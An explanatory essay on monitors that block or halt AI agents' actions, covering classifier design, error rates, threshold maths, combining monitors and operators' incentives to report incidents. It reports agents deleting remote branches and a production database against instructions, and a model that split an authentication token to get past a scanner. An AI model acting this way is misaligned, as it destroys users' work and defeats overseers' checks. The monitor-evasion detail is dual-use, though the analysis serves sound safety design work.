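# Monitors that halt AI actions: false positives, missed failures and honest incident reporting

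## What a halting monitor is and how it can fail

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, change files or move data. A halting monitor is a separate system that can block one of the agent's actions, pause its session or end its run. For example, a user tells an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work on the same code. Local branches exist only on the user's machine, while remote branches are on a server that colleagues share. The agent lists the remote branches, picks those whose names fit a pattern and issues a command to delete them. Before the command runs, a second model, called the classifier, reads and blocks it. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

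The example comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code is the company's programming agent, and in auto mode a classifier approves or blocks its actions in the user's place. Anthropic adapted the example from an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In the logged incident, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches. Anthropic designed the classifier to block such a deletion if an agent attempts it again.

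### The parts of a monitor

A monitor's judgment depends first on the information it receives. Anthropic's classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own prose or the output of the commands. Its designers removed the prose so that the agent could not argue the classifier into a bad decision, and the output because hostile instructions tend to arrive there, hidden in a web page or a file. As a result, the classifier lacks some basic facts. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a forced delete whose target is a variable set from earlier output. The classifier cannot tell which folder the command would erase, so it blocks the command until the agent writes out the path. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a different design for Codex, the company's programming agent. The reviewer reads command outputs and the agent's visible messages, though not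 its hidden reasoning. This gives the reviewer more evidence, but also more text that could mislead it.

Many actions never reach the monitor. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project unchecked because the user can inspect those edits through version control. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count for Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a walled-off area where the agent may act freely, so the reviewer could not have caught any harm they did. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

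Some monitors follow fixed rules, while others are language models that apply written criteria. Anthropic's is a language model and works in two stages. The first stage is fast, answers only yes or no, and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same material and may clear it. The criteria include block rules, exceptions to them, and a test of what the user authorised. Under that test, anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

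A monitor's threshold is the level of suspicion at which it stops an action. *AgentTether* (2026) scores how far each action departs from the agent's current intent and uses an explicit number as the threshold, strictest for destructive actions and loosest for gathering information. Anthropic's first pass gives only a yes or no, so the instruction to lean towards blocking serves as its threshold.

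A monitor's mildest response is to deny one action and let the agent continue. Claude receives the refusal with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. A stronger response is a pause, which *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines as suspending the run until a specified condition is met, with an optional time limit. The run resumes when the limit expires, so a designer who sets one has decided in advance to let the run continue even if the condition hasn't been met. *Learn then Bet* (2026) lists other options, including handing the task to a more capable model or ending the run and returning the best result so far.

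Some monitors escalate after repeated denials. Codex aborts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three in a row or twenty in a session. If no user was present, Anthropic's original design ended the process at that point. According to its September 2026 documentation, the agent instead keeps working and only the blocked action stays blocked.

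So far, people have made the decision to shut down a whole deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew a model built for very long tasks from internal use after it circumvented its restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a larger stop, in which the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while it tested its research environments and extended its monitoring.

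Users can override some stops. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* separates hard denials, which hold regardless of what the user says, from soft denials, which a listed exception or a user who names the exact action can override. For example, a user can lift the block on force-pushing, which overwrites shared history, by asking the agent to "force-push this branch", but not by asking it to "clean up the repo". Administrators can add deny rules that take effect before the classifier runs. If they use a soft denial instead, a developer in the same organisation can write an exception that overrides it. In Codex, a user can approve a single retry of a denied action, but the reviewer may still refuse it. None of these limits apply if the user turns the monitor off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) notes that a user can get past a hard denial by leaving auto mode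 or running the command by hand.

### Before or after, one action or many

A monitor has to check an action beforehand to prevent harm, because a later review can only find harm already done. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) notes that software that only listens to an agent's events cannot block the operation that triggered them. This matters more when nobody can undo the action. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that the need for monitoring during a run grows with the stakes, the irreversibility of the actions and the agent's powers. By that standard, the remote branches needed a check in advance, while an edit to a file under version control could be reviewed afterwards.

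Later review can still catch actions that an earlier check let through. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. The model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The second grade distinguishes cases where the agent overstepped from cases where it did what the user asked.

Monitors also differ in how much behaviour they judge at once. A single-action monitor judges each command separately, and OpenAI's long-running model showed how that can fail. After a scanner detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password, and blocked one of the model's attempts, the model split the token in two, disguised the halves and rebuilt it while the program ran, so that the whole string never appeared in one place. A trajectory monitor judges the sequence of actions. Here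 the sequence revealed the evasion, and the model had even written that it was evading the scanner. OpenAI later built a trajectory monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews the actions and may resume the work if the alarm was false.

The distinction is a matter of degree. Anthropic's classifier evaluates one pending action but reads much of the conversation that led up to it. When the software condenses a long session to save space, an earlier instruction such as "don't push" may be lost, and the classifier no longer enforces it.

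### How a monitor errs

A monitor that gives a verdict can be right in two ways and wrong in two.

| | The action is harmful | The action is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The monitor stops it** | Correct stop | False positive |
| **The monitor lets it run** | Missed failure | Correct pass |

Over-blocking means many false positives. The base rate is the share of all checked actions that are harmful, or the left-hand column's total divided by the table's total. Precision is the share of stops that were right, calculated from the top row alone. Precision is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which Anthropic defines as the fraction of harmless actions that the classifier blocks. When harmful actions are rare, a monitor can have both a low false positive rate and poor precision. The Codex count is not enough to calculate the base rate or precision, because it does not include how many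 of the seven denials were right or how many of the 713 approvals were wrong.

Actions are hard to sort into the table's columns because the same command can be right or wrong depending on what the user wanted. In the opening case, the block was a false positive if the user wanted the remote branches deleted, and a correct stop if not. Anthropic found the same difficulty behind most of the missed failures it examined, in which the classifier recognised the dangerous operation but treated a loosely related request as consent.

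The table counts errors but doesn't show how serious they are. Under deny-and-continue, a false positive usually leads to one retry; if every block ended the session, the same error could destroy hours of work. The harm from missed failures varies even more. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live production database against explicit instructions. They keep safety violations out of their average reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look good on average. Over-blocking can also lead to missed failures, because people bypass a safeguard that raises too many false alarms. OpenAI gave this reason for accepting that its automated code reviewer would catch somewhat fewer faults in return for fewer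 false alarms.

A monitor can also break and give no verdict. It fails closed if actions then stop, and fails open if they go ahead. Anthropic's *Error reference* describes a classifier in Claude Code that fails closed when it is overloaded or returns an unreadable answer. File reads and edits inside the project continue because they don't need its approval. If a conversation is too long for the classifier to read, Claude Code asks the user, or aborts the run if there is no user to ask. When an agent delegates work to a subagent, the classifier reviews the subagent's history at the end. Claude Code fails open if that review cannot take place, returning the results with a warning that they have not been checked. Codex distinguishes timeouts from denials and tells the agent that a timeout does not prove the action is dangerous.

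### What makes a monitor trusted

A monitor earns trust only if it does not share the agent's errors and if its verdicts do not depend on the operator's commercial interest. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the AI system and bears the cost when it is stopped. The two kinds of independence can come apart. An operator might buy its monitor from a rival developer, whose model makes different mistakes, and still set the threshold to suit its own deadlines. A regulator might have no stake in the outcome and run a copy of the very model it is checking. (Some AI safety research uses "trusted" more narrowly, for a model that its developers judge unlikely to work against its overseers.)

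Trębacz and colleagues defend separating the reviewer from the main agent because training pushes the agent to complete the task, and so to treat an approval step as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to rule on the action. This removes one source of error, but not the errors that two models share because they learned from similar data. The separation is also sometimes limited. The Codex reviewer is itself a Codex agent, and Anthropic's classifier, which normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, in some configurations runs on the same model as the agent it checks. A model that reads "clean up" as permission to delete may well read it the same way when it reviews the action. The monitor's input can also pass on the agent's errors. To a classifier watching a subagent, the main agent's instructions look like a user's, so everything the subagent does seems authorised. Anthropic therefore also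 checks the task when the main agent delegates it.

Commercial independence is much weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI each build the agent, build the monitor, choose what it blocks and publish the figures on how well it works. OpenAI writes that it made the first version of its trajectory monitor deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less without weakening it. An outsider can't tell whether that tuning was good calibration or a concession to impatient users. Outside testing helps somewhat. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode on attacks that Anthropic never saw, so Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to them, though it still sets the threshold. Partnership on AI questions whether market and policy incentives will lead operators to adopt monitoring at all, since it can cost about as much as the agents themselves.

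### Incidents, near misses and self-reports

An incident here is an event in which a system did harm or broke through a limit that its operator had set, such as the branch deletions recorded in Anthropic's log. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either because a monitor caught it or by luck. At Anthropic, an agent attempted to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of chips, but the classifier flagged the commands before they ran. At OpenAI, in a replay of earlier sessions under the new safeguards, a model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine. The safeguards missed it, and no harm followed only because the command timed out.

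Self-reporting means that an operator tells an authority or the public about its own failure before others find it. OpenAI's account of its long-running model is a public self-report, including the cases its new safeguards missed. Anthropic's story of the two thousand pods appeared in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The product had caught the near miss, so the story also served as advertising. A company risks little by publishing reports of that kind, so they are weak evidence of candour.

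Stopping and reporting are linked through the records that a monitor keeps. Claude Code lists blocked actions for the user under "Recently denied", and Codex records up to ten recent denials in each conversation. Each entry marks a possible failure that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. The record has gaps, however, because Claude Code denies an action without listing it when Anthropic's classifier produces no verdict. Reports can also lead to stops. Once OpenAI knew what its long-running model had been doing, it stopped using the model until it had built new safeguards. When an operator reports a failure to an authority, somebody else may decide whether to stop using the system. An operator that switches its monitor off loses both the stops and the list of denials.

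## What halting can prevent and where to set the threshold, in theory

A monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce rules of the form "this never happens" but not "this eventually happens", however good its judgment. The computer scientist Fred Schneider proved this in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). His proof treats a program only as a sequence of steps, so it applies to an AI agent issuing commands as well as to the firewalls and operating systems he had in mind.

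### Rules that a stop can enforce

Schneider's monitor checks each step a program is about to take and either allows it or ends the program. It has a record of earlier steps, but no information about later ones or about what the program would have done with different inputs. This puts three conditions on any rule it can enforce. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. A violation must show after a finite number of steps, or the monitor could never detect it. And once a partial run breaks the rule, no later step may repair the violation, because the program could end before that step. Computer scientists call a rule that meets these conditions a safety property.

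In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. In the first, the program may do anything. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches to the second state, where it permits every step except sending and ends the program if it tries to send. An operator might want this rule for an agent that handles customer records. The hard part is defining "send", because a system may offer many ways to get a message out, some obscure, and the designer has to find them all. OpenAI's scanner for authentication tokens had a similar gap, because it caught only whole tokens and the model split one in two.

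A rule against leaking secrets is not a safety property, because whether a message leaks a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. The monitor observes only the actual run, so designers enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, and accept that it also stops some harmless messages. These false positives come from the limits on what the monitor can observe and would remain even if its judgment were perfect.

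Rules that require an action are even harder to enforce. Suppose a seller must deliver after a customer pays. The monitor can block the seller from doing anything except delivering, but if the seller does nothing, there is no step to block, and the seller could still deliver later. Similarly, if an operator wants an agent to restart a service after maintenance, a halting monitor can block all other work until the agent does so, but it can't restart the service itself.

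A monitor cannot enforce a deadline such as "back within ten minutes" by halting the program, even though the deadline fails at a definite moment. Schneider points out that the monitor would have to stop time, because after the program ends, the minutes keep passing and the service stays down. A monitor can enforce a limit counted in program steps, since a stopped program takes no more steps. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* mentions another limit on a monitor's control, which arises when an agent delegates work to a remote agent. The local monitor may receive status updates but have no power over what the remote agent does.

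Even when a rule is of the right kind, a monitor can enforce it only if it receives every relevant step, can stop the program, and is safe from tampering by it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* gives a short proof for AI agents based on these requirements. The proof assumes that every effect passes through a checkpoint, that the checkpoint handles actions one at a time and rejects any that would break the rule, and that a rejection or a breakdown blocks the action. The run starts out within the rule, and each action that gets through keeps it there, so the rule is never broken. Agents that run commands in parallel can violate the one-at-a-time assumption. Two commands may be harmless alone but break the rule together, and the monitor may approve both before either has taken effect.

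In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested guards that check, just before an agent writes to a database, whether the record has changed since the agent read it. One guard was not fully independent of the agent, because it took the record's version number from the agent's proposal. It allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. A guard that used the version number logged by the surrounding software allowed none.

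Schneider's monitor ends the program at the first violation, while Claude Code's classifier denies the action and lets the agent try something else. Schneider considered the second approach and concluded that it doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules. Its benefit is that it saves work. But the designer has to word the rule carefully, because if it forbids even attempting an unapproved action, one blocked attempt violates it permanently. A monitor that acts on every violation will then reject all later requests, including properly approved ones.

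### What holding actions back adds

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* describes a monitor, called an edit automaton, that can also suppress and insert actions. It can report to the program that an action has succeeded while holding it back, then release the held actions once the whole sequence has become acceptable. Databases treat transactions in a similar way. In the seller's case, the monitor would hold the payment until the seller delivers and then let both through. It still can't produce a delivery, but no payment takes effect without one. The same method enforces a rule that a program which does anything must eventually run an audit, because the monitor holds back everything the program does until the audit.

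This works only if the run keeps returning to points at which everything so far is acceptable. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that must eventually close every resource it opens. If the program always opens the next resource before it closes the previous one, something is open at every moment, so the monitor would hold back the entire run forever, even though the program obeys the rule. An edit automaton also can't enforce a rule that a program must eventually finish. An operator can cap the number of steps instead, but this cuts off some runs that would have finished a little later.

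A monitor can hold back only some of an AI agent's actions until it has seen their results. It can keep file changes in a separate copy and release them after the tests pass. It can't wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it, because there will be no reply until somebody outside receives the email. The monitor therefore has to judge messages and requests to other companies' servers before they leave.

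### Why stopping needs a safe state

Both theories rely on the assumption that it is acceptable for a program to do nothing more. Ligatti and colleagues explicitly require every rule to accept the empty run, in which the program never acts, because otherwise the monitor would have no permitted response left. If a safety property accepts a run, it also accepts that run cut short at any step. Many real tasks cannot be stopped safely at every step. A flight cannot acceptably end halfway, and an agent converting a customer database to a new format may leave it unreadable if a monitor ends the run between two steps. These tasks need a safe state, in which the system can be left stopped without causing harm, and a way to reach it from wherever the monitor intervenes.

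Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, devised the Simplex architecture, in which a simple backup takes over when a more complex program fails. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, remove or alter items. If the fast program exceeds a time limit or its result is out of order, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final answer is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that even a human could take the fast program's place.

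When software controls a machine, there may be no way to check whether a command is correct. Sha's monitor checks only whether the backup controller could still keep the machine stable after the command, which is easier. It rejects commands that might make this impossible and allows all others. The Boeing 777, Sha's real-world example, has a sophisticated controller for normal flight and a secondary one derived from the older Boeing 747. When the sophisticated controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary one can handle.

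With a backup in place, a false positive temporarily switches the system to simpler control instead of leaving it with none. Sha requires that faults in the complex component can't corrupt the backup, that the backup acts in time, and that it works correctly despite those faults. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, presents Simplex as a general technique for combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

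For a coding agent, version control serves much the same purpose as the backup controller, since somebody can restore the old file after a bad edit. The analogy is weaker for agents with broader tasks. Engineers can calculate the conditions from which an aircraft's controller will recover, but they have no comparable calculation for an agent that negotiates with suppliers or runs a company's accounts, so its monitor has to use an estimate of the probability of harm.

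### Deriving the threshold

Ligatti and colleagues want a monitor to be sound, meaning that whatever it lets through obeys the rule it enforces, and transparent, meaning that it leaves runs that already obey the rule unchanged. A missed failure violates soundness, and a false positive violates transparency. If the monitor can't distinguish a harmful action from a harmless one, it must either allow both or halt both, so it will be wrong about one of them. Which error is preferable depends on how much harm each would do.

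Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, given everything the monitor has observed. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a missed failure, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Stopping the action is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of a stop is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting it run is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_FN. The general principle, which Elkan (2001) sets out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. The monitor should therefore stop the action when

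p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed failure and a false positive are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed failure is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1%, and if it is a thousand times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1%. The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because it is already part of p.

How much work a false positive wastes depends on what the monitor does when it stops an action. Suppose a missed failure wastes 10,000 minutes of work. If the monitor denies a single action and the agent loses one minute retrying, the monitor should deny any action with more than a 0.01% chance of harm. If the monitor can only end the run, which loses two hours of work, the threshold is about 1.2%.

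Without a safe state, even a correct stop does damage. If that damage is C_S, the threshold becomes C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN − C_S), which rises to 100% as C_S approaches C_FN. Once C_S reaches C_FN, no stop is worthwhile, even if harm is certain, because stopping is at least as bad as letting the action run. A backup controller lowers both C_S and C_FP, which lowers the threshold and lets the monitor stop actions on weaker suspicion.

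The derivation also assumes that the costs don't affect the estimate of p. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, found that they did affect it in most of the language models they tested. They had four models review patches (proposed code changes) and estimate the chance that each would fail its tests. One version of the prompt gave equal costs for accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one. Another made accepting a bad patch ten times as costly and stated the matching threshold. Estimates for the same patch differed between the two versions by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Some of this was ordinary variation between repeated calls, but for three of the four models the shift was clearly larger than that variation.

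Three of the models shifted in the less cautious direction, reporting lower risk on average when told that bad patches cost more. In one set of cases, Mistral's model returned the exact threshold from the prompt as its risk estimate 37 times out of 80. It never did so in the matched cases where the prompt didn't contain that number. Kudum and colleagues also tried a modular design, in which the reviewer estimates the risk without being told the costs, a second model adds its own score, and ordinary code applies the threshold. Their experiment concerned code review, and monitors of agents' actions may behave differently, but the results are a reason to be wary of setting the threshold through an instruction to the model, as the first stage of Anthropic's classifier does. An operator who sees only a yes or no can't tell whether the instruction moved the threshold or distorted the model's judgment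 of risk.

### When to stop everything

Stopping every action is the right policy when even the safest-looking one has a probability of harm above the threshold. Kudum and colleagues' modular system reached this point when accepting a bad patch counted as ten times worse than rejecting a good one, and it rejected every patch. Each software issue in their data came with one good patch and one bad one, so rejecting both meant a loss of one unit per issue. When the models made the decision themselves under the ten-to-one prompt, they did worse, losing 1.4 to 3.7 units per issue. When the two errors counted equally, the modular system did better than rejecting everything. It accepted 58% to 68% of the patches and lost 0.69 to 0.85 units per issue. Its scores therefore contained some information, but not enough to put any patch's risk below 9.1%, the threshold at ten to one.

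The ten-to-one ratio alone doesn't justify a blanket stop. Half of the patches in the experiment were bad by design. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor has no other information about an action, the chance of harm is 0.01%, and at ten to one the action should run. A blanket stop makes sense when harm is common, when a missed failure would do enormous harm, or when the monitor can barely distinguish good actions from bad.

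In the last case, the better remedy may be to give the monitor more relevant information. Zheng and colleagues compared three guards on database writes in which something had changed between the agent's reading and its writing. For example, an agent plans to promote a snapshot (a saved copy of some data) that has passed validation. If the snapshot has since failed validation, the promotion is unsafe, but if somebody has only updated an audit field, it is still safe. Across 1,600 harmless changes, a guard that reacted to any change in the system blocked every write, one that reacted to changes in the record blocked 80%, and one that checked the conditions for a safe write blocked none. All three prevented every unsafe write under the hazards that the researchers had declared in advance, so the extra blocking by the first two guards added no protection against those hazards. However, the third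 guard missed all five additional hazards that fell outside its stated conditions.

### A worked example

Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor stops 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of harmful ones. The base rate is an assumption, but Anthropic has published these error rates for auto mode. Out of a million actions, 100 are harmful, and the monitor stops 83 of them. It also stops about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless actions. Its precision is 83 out of roughly 4,083, or 2%, so about 49 of every 50 stops are wrong.

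A stricter setting stops 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of harmful ones. Per million actions, it produces about 81,000 more false positives than the laxer setting and 10.4 fewer misses, or about 7,800 extra false positives for every miss avoided. The laxer setting is better only if a miss is less than about 7,800 times as bad as a false positive. The table also includes the two extremes, running no monitor and stopping every action.

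| Setting | False positives per million actions | Missed failures per million actions | Precision | Cheapest option when one miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 100 | No stops | Fewer than 48 false positives |
| Laxer | 4,000 | 17 | 2% | 48 to 7,800 false positives |
| Stricter | 85,000 | 6.6 | 0.1% | 7,800 to 139,000 false positives |
| Stop everything | 999,900 | 0 | 0.01% | More than 139,000 false positives |

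Even with a precision of 2%, the laxer monitor is better than none if a miss does more harm than 48 false positives. If a false positive wastes one minute of work, the laxer monitor is worthwhile when a miss wastes more than 48 minutes, and the stricter setting is worthwhile when a miss wastes more than 7,800 minutes, or 130 hours. Losing a production database could easily waste that much work, while losing a local branch probably would not. This is an argument for setting different thresholds for different kinds of action, as *AgentTether* does when it treats destructive actions most strictly.

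These figures depend heavily on the base rate, which operators rarely know. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, the laxer setting's precision would be about 17%, and the stricter setting would become worthwhile once a miss was as bad as about 780 false positives. At one in 100, precision would be about 68% and the break-even point about 77. The same monitor at the same settings could therefore be a nuisance in one company and too lax in another, such as one whose agents read many web pages containing hostile instructions.

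Even a low false positive rate makes false stops likely in long sessions. If errors are independent, a monitor with a 0.4% false positive rate has about an 87% chance of making at least one false stop in 500 harmless actions (1 − 0.996^500). By comparison, a session of that length has about a 5% chance of containing any harmful action. If the monitor only denies the action, the agent faces an average of two needless retries. If it ends the run at the first stop, most runs of this length will not finish. To wrongly end fewer than 10% of 500-action runs, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.02%, a twentieth of the rate assumed here.

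The 87% figure is probably too high because it assumes that false stops are independent. Certain kinds of work are likely to trigger the same mistake repeatedly, so some users would get many false stops and others none. At the same average rate, more sessions would then have no false stops. The users who do get them would have a much worse time than the average suggests, and they have the most reason to switch the monitor off.

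An operator loses work to false positives, but customers or strangers may suffer much of the harm from a miss. Suppose that a miss does as much damage as 20,000 false positives, and that the operator bears a quarter of it. The operator then loses as much from a miss as from 5,000 false positives, so it loses less with the laxer setting, even though the stricter setting would reduce total losses. The operator can therefore apply the formula correctly and still choose a threshold that is too lax for everyone else.

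### Combining monitors

Moving the threshold reduces either false positives or missed failures but increases the other. Adding a second monitor can result in fewer of both than making the first one stricter, provided the two don't make the same mistakes. Schneider showed that several monitors running side by side, each able to stop the program, together enforce all of their rules. With two monitors, engineers call this one-out-of-two voting because either one can stop the program.

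If each monitor wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions and misses 1% of harmful ones, and their errors are independent, the error rates of a combined system depend on how many monitors must agree to stop an action. With one-out-of-two voting, either monitor can stop an action, so a harmful one gets through only if both miss it. The probability of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But a harmless action also needs both monitors to pass it, so the rate of false stops rises to 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2%. If both monitors must agree before a stop, false stops fall to 0.01% and misses rise to about 2%. Two-out-of-three voting, which some nuclear reactors use for emergency shutdowns, lowers both rates below a single monitor's 1%. At least two of the three monitors have to make the same error, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

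The last two columns of the table assume that one error in ten has a shared cause that misleads all the monitors together.

| Voting rule | False stops, independent errors | Misses, independent errors | False stops, one error in ten shared | Misses, one error in ten shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One-out-of-two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 1.89% | 0.11% |
| Two-out-of-two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.11% | 1.89% |
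| Two-out-of-three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Even this modest amount of sharing makes misses about eleven times as frequent under one-out-of-two voting, and both kinds of error about four times as frequent under two-out-of-three voting. If the monitors shared all their errors, the extra monitors would not help.

In the worked example, two independent monitors at the laxer setting, either of which can stop an action, would have a false-stop rate of about 0.8% and miss 2.9% of harmful actions. That is better on both counts than a single monitor at the stricter setting (8.5% and 6.6%). But if half of the misses had a shared cause, the pair would miss about 9%, more than the stricter monitor alone. A large overlap in misses is plausible, because a second language model could easily misread the user's consent in the same way as the first.

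Kudum and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence of such overlap. The monitor was a model from a different company than any of the reviewers. It was more accurate alone than three of the four reviewers, and adding their scores to its own did not improve accuracy. The fourth reviewer was more accurate than the monitor, but combining the two reduced that reviewer's average squared error only from 0.2216 to 0.2199, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a second model from another developer may therefore provide less protection than the voting arithmetic implies. Sha (2001) had already questioned the belief that diversity makes software robust.

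Monitors are more likely to fail for different reasons when they check different things. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* describes an agent that repairs computer systems after an incident and then sends a report to an outside party. One monitor checks the order of events and blocks the repair unless the agent has approval and a recent backup. Another checks the report's contents and destination. If a misleading request makes the first monitor wrongly conclude that the repair was approved, the second can still check the address on the report, because the request doesn't change it.

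## When an operator gains from honest reporting, in theory

Suppose an AI agent has corrupted a customer's records and only the operator knows. The operator can tell the authority or keep quiet. Reporting is sure to bring a loss, while silence brings a larger loss, but only if somebody finds out. Since the 1990s, economists and legal scholars have modelled this choice for polluters, banks and employers. An AI operator must also consider that the authority may stop the system.

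### The reporting inequality

Let p be the probability that the authority discovers a failure that the operator has not reported. The operator then pays a penalty F and loses a further H because the authority halts the system. An operator that reports pays a reduced penalty r, and also loses H if reports lead to halts. If the operator considers only its own costs, it reports when

r + H < p(F + H).

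Suppose r is $1 million, H is $10 million and F is $20 million. Reporting then costs $11 million. If p is 0.3, silence costs 0.3 × $30 million = $9 million on average, so the operator keeps quiet. If an independent monitor keeps records that the operator can't delete, and this raises p to 0.5, silence costs $15 million on average and the operator reports. The two options cost the same when p is 11/30, or about 37%.

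At p = 0.3, even a safe harbour that waives the whole penalty would not make reporting the cheaper option, because the halt alone costs 10. The authority would do better to shorten the halt for operators that report. With r at 1, reporting becomes the cheaper option if the halt costs less than 8. Raising F above about 27 would also work, but it would give operators more reason to avoid creating evidence.

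If the monitor has already halted the system, the operator loses H whether or not it reports honestly. H then drops out of the comparison, and the test becomes r < pF.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports lead to halts, p = 0.3 | 11 | 9 | Silence |
| Reports lead to halts, p = 0.5 | 11 | 15 | Reporting |
| Reports do not lead to halts, p = 0.3 | 1 | 9 | Reporting |
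| The monitor has already halted the system, p = 0.3 | 1, plus the 10 already lost | 6, plus the 10 already lost | Reporting |

The last row assumes that a report doesn't prolong the halt. Suppose instead that an operator that stays silent can restart the system after losing 2, while one that reports loses the full 10. The extra 8 raises the loss from reporting to 9, compared with 0.3 × 28 = 8.4 from silence. An operator that can lift its own halts therefore has less reason to report than one that needs somebody else's permission. If the inequality describes real operators, they should report more often after a halt they can't lift than after equally serious failures that left the system running.

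### What a confession should cost

The inequality extends a simpler one, without halts, from *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994). In that model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act, and an authority examines some of them at random. Offenders report themselves if the reduced penalty is no more than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of an examination, or r ≤ pF in the notation used here. If the authority sets r equal to pF, the expected penalty is the same as it was without self-reporting, so deterrence is unchanged. The authority saves money because it does not have to examine people who have confessed.

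By this reasoning, r = 1 is too generous. With F at 20 and p at 0.3, the authority could charge a reporting operator almost 6 and still receive the report. At r = 1, the average penalty for a failure falls from 6 to 1, so the operator has less reason to prevent the next one. In the model, the recommended discount is F(1 − p), which is 14 at p = 0.3, 10 at p = 0.5 and 2 at p = 0.9. Kaplow and Shavell therefore favour a large reduction for somebody who confesses when the police have little evidence, and a small one when they have a lot. An operator that reports only after an independent monitor has sent its log to the authority should get very little discount.

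Self-reporting saves less money under some methods of enforcement. Police officers posted at the roadside must stay there even if some drivers confess to speeding. Similarly, a halting monitor has to check every action however many failures the operator reports, so the savings would come from shorter investigations afterwards. Handling reports also costs money. At p = 0.3, the scheme saves resources only if an examination costs more than about 2.3 times as much as handling a report, which is a reason to exempt trivial failures.

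Everyone reports truthfully in this model when the penalties are set correctly. Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why real people don't, and one is that some people know their chance of detection is unusually low. If the authority sets r at 6 because p averages 0.3, an operator whose failure left no witnesses and no outside records will still keep quiet. Self-reports should therefore come disproportionately from operators who expected to be caught anyway. Researchers could test this by comparing self-reported failures with those discovered in other ways.

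### When a monitor's records count against its owner

In the model p is fixed, but an operator that controls its own monitor can lower it. It can make the monitor less sensitive, exempt whole categories of action, or leave the logs unread and delete them early. If such changes reduce p from 0.5 to 0.3, the cheapest response to a failure is no longer reporting, which costs 11, but silence, which costs 9. The operator saves 2 per failure, although it will probably have more failures.

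Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, analysed the same problem for companies whose employees break the law. They consider strict liability, under which a company pays for its employees' offences however carefully it supervised them. Internal monitoring then lowers the company's costs by deterring some offences, but raises them by making the authority more likely to discover the rest, because investigators can demand the company's records.

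In their example, five employees commit an offence if the company doesn't monitor them, and the authority has a 1/5 chance of detecting each offence. If the fine per offence is F, the company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F, or F. With monitoring, only three employees offend, but the chance of detection rises to 1/2, so the company expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × F, or 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring. The company therefore doesn't monitor, and a higher fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

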